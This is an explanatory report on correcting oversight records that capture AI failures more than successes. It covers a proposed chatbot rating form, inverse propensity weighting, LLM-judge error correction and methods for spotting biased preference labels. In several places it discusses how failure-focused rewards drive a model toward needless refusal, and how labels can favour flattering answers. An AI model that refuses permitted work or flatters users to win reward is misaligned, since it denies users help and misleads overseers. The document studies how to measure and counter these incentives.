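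Some hospitals let staff report excellent care as well as accidents and near misses. This solves the problem of overseers having no way to report successes. Because both kinds of report are voluntary, the ratio between them doesn't measure how often care is good, and staff are likely to report exceptional care more than merely competent care. The main benefit for AI would be a collection of excellent answers with explanations of why they were good. Anthropic's experiments suggest that models learn much more from such examples than from answers in which nothing went wrong.

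### A proposed rating form

The form below combines these findings into a proposal for rating one chatbot answer. Nobody has tested it, and a developer would need to adjust the starting point values.

| Step | What the rater does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and lists three things a good answer must do, before seeing the answer | None |
| 2 | Marks each of the three as done, partly done or missing | 3, 1 or 0 each |
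| 3 | Highlights anything else that helps the user | +1 each, up to 2 |
| 4 | Highlights errors, and checks one factual claim that software has picked at random | −1 if minor, −3 if major |
| 5 | Says whether any error makes the answer unsafe to use | If so, the total becomes −5 |
| 6 | If the chatbot declined, says whether it was right to and whether it explained itself (replaces steps 2 to 5) | 6 if right and well explained, 3 if right but abrupt, 0 if needless |
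| 7 | Gives an overall score from 0 to 100 and says whether they would have been satisfied | Kept separately |

Software would record who the rater was, how long they took and whether the answer came from a random sample, a complaint or an alarm.

Suppose a user wants an email asking their landlord to repair a boiler. The rater decides that the email must describe the fault, ask for a repair by a certain date and give a phone number. The chatbot's draft describes the fault (3), asks for a repair without a date (1) and gives the number (3). It also suggests attaching a photo (1) but gets the day of the breakdown wrong (−3). The draft scores 5 out of a possible 11, and a needless refusal would score 0. On a form that recorded only errors, the draft would score −3 and rank below the refusal.

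The limit in step 3 means that five more suggestions would add only one point. The list in step 1 is short because long lists reward padding, and the rater writes it first so that the answer doesn't influence what counts as good. For common requests, a specialist could write it once. The 5-point penalty in step 5 should vary with the possible harm. If a good answer typically earns 9 points, a penalty of 5 makes an attempt score higher on average than a needless refusal when the attempt has more than a 36% chance of being good rather than unsafe. A penalty of 81 would raise that threshold to 90%.

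The form would probably take five or six minutes, mostly because of the fact check. Raters could complete about 1,100 forms in 100 hours. If they only picked the better answer in each pair, they could judge about 1,700 answers in that time, at the speed CH-Wang and colleagues measured. Developers should try the form on a small scale first. Lambert describes a typical $500,000 contract for human ratings in which much of the early work is thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle what they want.

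A developer can test this form by planting merits and faults in answers and randomly assigning raters to use either this form or the developer's current one. The form works if raters who use it notice more of the planted merits without missing more of the faults. If they also report those merits in versions of the answers that don't contain them, the form is inflating praise, and the developer should remove step 3 before trying again.

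## Correcting for successes that went unrecorded

A better form improves only future ratings. If overseers recorded most failures but few successes in the existing ratings, the developer can sometimes correct for this by estimating how much is missing. The estimate requires a new round of full reviews, and the correction makes the results noisier.

### Estimating the noticing rates

The developer draws a random sample of outputs, has reviewers judge every one, and compares their verdicts with the ordinary record. Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers, and overseers have recorded 800 successes and 1,800 failures. Reviewers then judge 200 answers chosen at random.

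| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 160 | 40 |
| Of these, already in the ordinary record | 16 | 36 |
| Estimated noticing rate | s = 10% | f = 90% |

The estimate of s rests on only 16 answers, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses a formula that gives a more precise estimate from the same sample. It divides the number of recorded successes by the estimated number that occurred, which here is 800 / (10,000 × 0.8) = 10%. The only uncertain figure is the 80% success rate, which could be between about 74% and 86% given the sample size, so s lies between about 9% and 11%. For f, the direct comparison is more precise, with a range of 77% to 96%, while the formula gives 69% or higher.

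A developer who only wanted the chatbot's overall success rate could stop here, since the random sample already provides it. The noticing rates let the developer weight each of the 2,600 recorded answers for training. The developer can also apply them to later records, as long as the overseers' habits stay the same.

### Dividing by the noticing rates

Each recorded success now counts as 1/s successes, and each recorded failure as 1/f failures. In the example of 100 answers, the 8 recorded successes become 8 / 0.1 = 80, and the 18 recorded failures become 18 / 0.9 = 20. The estimated success rate rises from 31% to 80%. This works because a good answer has probability s of being recorded and counts as 1/s when it is, so on average it contributes s × 1/s = 1. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity scoring.

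The same weights make trying worthwhile again for the parcel robot. A recorded success now gets a reward of 10 and a recorded failure gets −1.11. With an 80% chance of success, the average reward for trying is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 1.11 = 0.6, compared with −0.10 without the correction. The chance of success needed to make trying worthwhile falls from 90% back to 50%.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on song ratings from Yahoo, where the slant probably ran the other way, since people tend to rate what they like. They trained on over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, and estimated the noticing rates from about 2,700 ratings of songs picked at random. On other randomly picked songs, the weights cut the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a test with coats from a simulated online shop, the weights cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09. For that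 test, the researchers estimated the rates from facts about the shoppers and the coats, and used the ratings of randomly picked coats only to measure the error.

The rates don't have to be exact. If the developer estimated s at 20% when it was really 10%, the corrected success rate would be 67%. An estimate of 5% would give 89%. Both are much closer to the truth than 31%. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, even very poor estimates of the rates never made the evaluation worse than leaving the record uncorrected.

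### What the correction costs

After reweighting, a few entries account for most of the total. If overseers happened to record 11 successes instead of 8, the corrected count would be 110 good answers out of 100.

Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1. With complete records, the variance per answer is 1 − (2p − 1)², or 0.64 when p is 0.8. With reweighted records it is

p/s + (1 − p)/f − (2p − 1)² = 8 + 0.22 − 0.36 = 7.86,

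which is about 12 times as much. The developer would need about 1,200 answers to measure the average as precisely as 100 complete records would.

The developer can recover much of this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of answers. 11 recorded successes then give 110 / (110 + 20) = 85%. The table shows the variance in large samples as a multiple of the variance with complete records, with f still at 0.9.

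| Successes recorded (s) | Dividing by the number of answers | Dividing by the sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 12 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 25 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 125 | 21 |

The second method introduces a small bias, which was negligible in Schnabel and colleagues' tests. The method helps with measurement but not with training, because dividing every candidate model's score by the same total doesn't change which model scores best. For training, they suggest that overestimating very small noticing rates may help, because it limits the largest weights, though it also adds some bias.

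### Successes that no weight can restore

If s is zero, the record contains no successes, so weighting can't correct for the missing ones. A developer who knows f and the number of answers can still work out the average by subtraction. With 100 answers and f = 0.9, 18 recorded failures imply 20 failures and therefore 80 successes. But that means drawing conclusions from the absence of a record, with the risks described earlier, and it gives training no examples of good answers. Someone would have to review some of the answers that had no recorded verdict.

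Correction is harder when overseers notice some kinds of success more often than others. Suppose half of the chatbot's 80 good answers succeed visibly, for instance by fixing a program that then runs. The other half succeed quietly, such as by warning of a problem that the user then avoids. Overseers record 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second, for an average of 10%.

| Kind of success | Number that occurred | Recorded on average | After dividing by 10% | After dividing by its own rate |
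|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 40 | 7.6 | 76 | 40 |
| Quiet | 40 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |

Dividing the number of recorded successes by the average recording rate gives the right total but badly distorts the mixture of successes. A developer checking only the success rate would see a correct 80%, even though a model trained on the weighted record would learn almost entirely from visible successes. Using a separate rate for each kind of success corrects the mixture on average, but each recorded warning then gets a weight of 100, and about two thirds of such batches contain no recorded warning.

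Overseers probably tend to record some kinds of success more often than others. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that recorded positive examples are often the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. They found that allowing for this improved their classifiers even when they didn't know how the selection worked. But according to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024), modelling the selection fails if it depends on something missing from the data. For example, if overseers miss more successes when they are watching two systems at once, the developer needs to know when they were doing so.

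*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite of failure-focused oversight, in which only successes are recorded. A chatbot user might copy a good factual answer but rarely copies a reply in casual conversation, however good it is. The method trains two models together. One predicts whether the user liked the answer, and the other predicts whether a user who liked it would take an action such as copying it. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect.

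| Dataset | No correction | Inverse weighting | Both models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Inverse weighting did little here because the researchers tested a version that treated every uncopied answer as bad. They also simulated the copying, so the results don't show how well the method would work with real users. A record of copies alone can't separate how often users like an answer from how often they copy the answers they like. If users copy 10% of a certain kind of answer, they may like all of them and seldom copy, or like one in ten and always copy those. For records that focus on failures, a developer would need separate noticing models for f and s, and a fully reviewed sample to tell which explanation is right.

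### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Full human review is expensive, so a developer may ask a language model to review the random sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct for the model's errors. People check some of the model's verdicts to find out how often it approves good and bad answers. Suppose it approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it approves 78% of the sample, the true success rate is (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 80%.

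This correction is unreliable when too few answers are checked. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film dataset where one of the two rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that if the reviewer barely distinguishes good answers from bad, even a small mismatch between the checked answers and the rest can badly bias the result.

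Engineers can also correct the rewards during training. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, set aside 20% of a collection of school mathematics problems to measure a reward model's errors. One reward model approved only 2% of bad answers but rejected 39% of good ones, so it roughly resembles an overseer who misses successes. The correction replaced its rewards of 1 and 0 with 1.67 and −0.03. When trained on the corrected rewards, a small Llama model scored 59.2% instead of 52.5%, and a small Qwen model scored 73.2% instead of 70.9%.

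It isn't obvious why this helped. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1.7 and can't change which answers training favours. It may mainly strengthen the reward relative to a penalty for drifting from the original model, in which case lowering that penalty might work as well. Dividing by s and f, by contrast, raises successes and failures by different factors and leaves silence at zero.

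Both corrections assume that errors are random within each group. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one correction of this type failed when labeling errors depended on the question, even though the researchers gave it the true error rates. Error rates also change as the system improves. One checker in the survey caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A developer should therefore remeasure f and s on each new version's own answers.

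### Trusting doubtful comparisons less

Reweighting treats everything on record as correct. Two other methods look for individual judgements that may be wrong.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change how much a reward model learns from each preference comparison. They multiply the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β, which stands for how far to trust the rater. At β = 1, the formula is unchanged. At β = 0.05, a gap of two points gives the better answer a 52% chance of being picked instead of 88%, so the choice is nearly a coin toss and the reward model learns little from it. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

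β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which trust falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train a language model.

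| Test set | Correct answers with adjusted trust | Correct answers with fixed or random trust |
|---|---|---|
| CogBias (2,900 test questions) | 67.6% | About 2% |
| BRU (21 test questions) | 49.2% | 9–10% |

The baselines did so badly because most of their training labels were wrong. A fairer comparison for CogBias is the original model, which scored 42.4% without this training. The method depends heavily on the language model used to detect bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points relative to the baseline for the 21 biases that this detector recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four where it was close to guessing.

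### Tracing labels that do harm

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, start from a small set of comparisons they trust. They use an influence function to estimate how much the reward model's error on that set would change if one training label counted slightly more. They treat labels that would increase the error as suspect.

To test this, the researchers altered some labels in a set of 15,000 to favour long or flattering answers. Given an altered label and an unaltered one, the method ranked the altered one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would score 50%. They then looked for length bias in the original human labels. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. Since 38 of the suspicious labels were right,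 a developer should send suspicious labels for review instead of reversing them automatically.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of overseers who give failures too much weight. The researchers simulated an expert and a novice who agreed on an answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and length but weighed them differently. They used influence functions to find which of the novice's labels conflicted with the expert's, and adjusting the novice's weights to match raised agreement between the two by 15.8%. The simulation assumed that the novice saw every merit the expert saw, but an overseer who focuses on failures may miss some.

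Neither method was designed for overseers who overlook successes. To adapt the first, a developer would have the language model check whether the rater rejected an answer for a small fault despite a larger merit. The model would have to notice merits that the rater missed, so the developer should first test it on answers with planted merits. The second method would need trusted comparisons in which a useful answer with a minor error is rightly preferred to an empty answer with no errors. About 50 might be enough, judging by Min and colleagues' results, but they should come from the same kind of conversation as the training data. When the researchers took their trusted set from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. Even if both adaptations worked, they would only correct existing comparisons, so successes that no overseer judged would still be missing.

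### Does strain change what raters prefer?

Noticing rates may also depend on the rater's state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under sustained stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most of the evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

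More data would not remove such a shift. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Raters who would have split 50–50 on a pair of answers then split 53–47, however many take part. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also shift together. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

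The proposed audit would give language models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and sample at least five answers to each. If the hypothesis is right, heavy reassurance should appear mostly in the answers about distress. A pilot would compare three training stages of one openly available model, Tulu 3. It could test whether the measurements work, but not whether strain causes the pattern, partly because another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for the second stage.

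A direct test needs records that only developers and their suppliers hold, such as who rated what, when, and after how much distressing material. A developer could also use these records to study missing successes, by comparing the ordinary record with full reviews for each hour of a shift to see whether s, the share of successes that get recorded, falls as raters tire. If it does, a success recorded in the last hour should get a larger weight than one recorded in the first.
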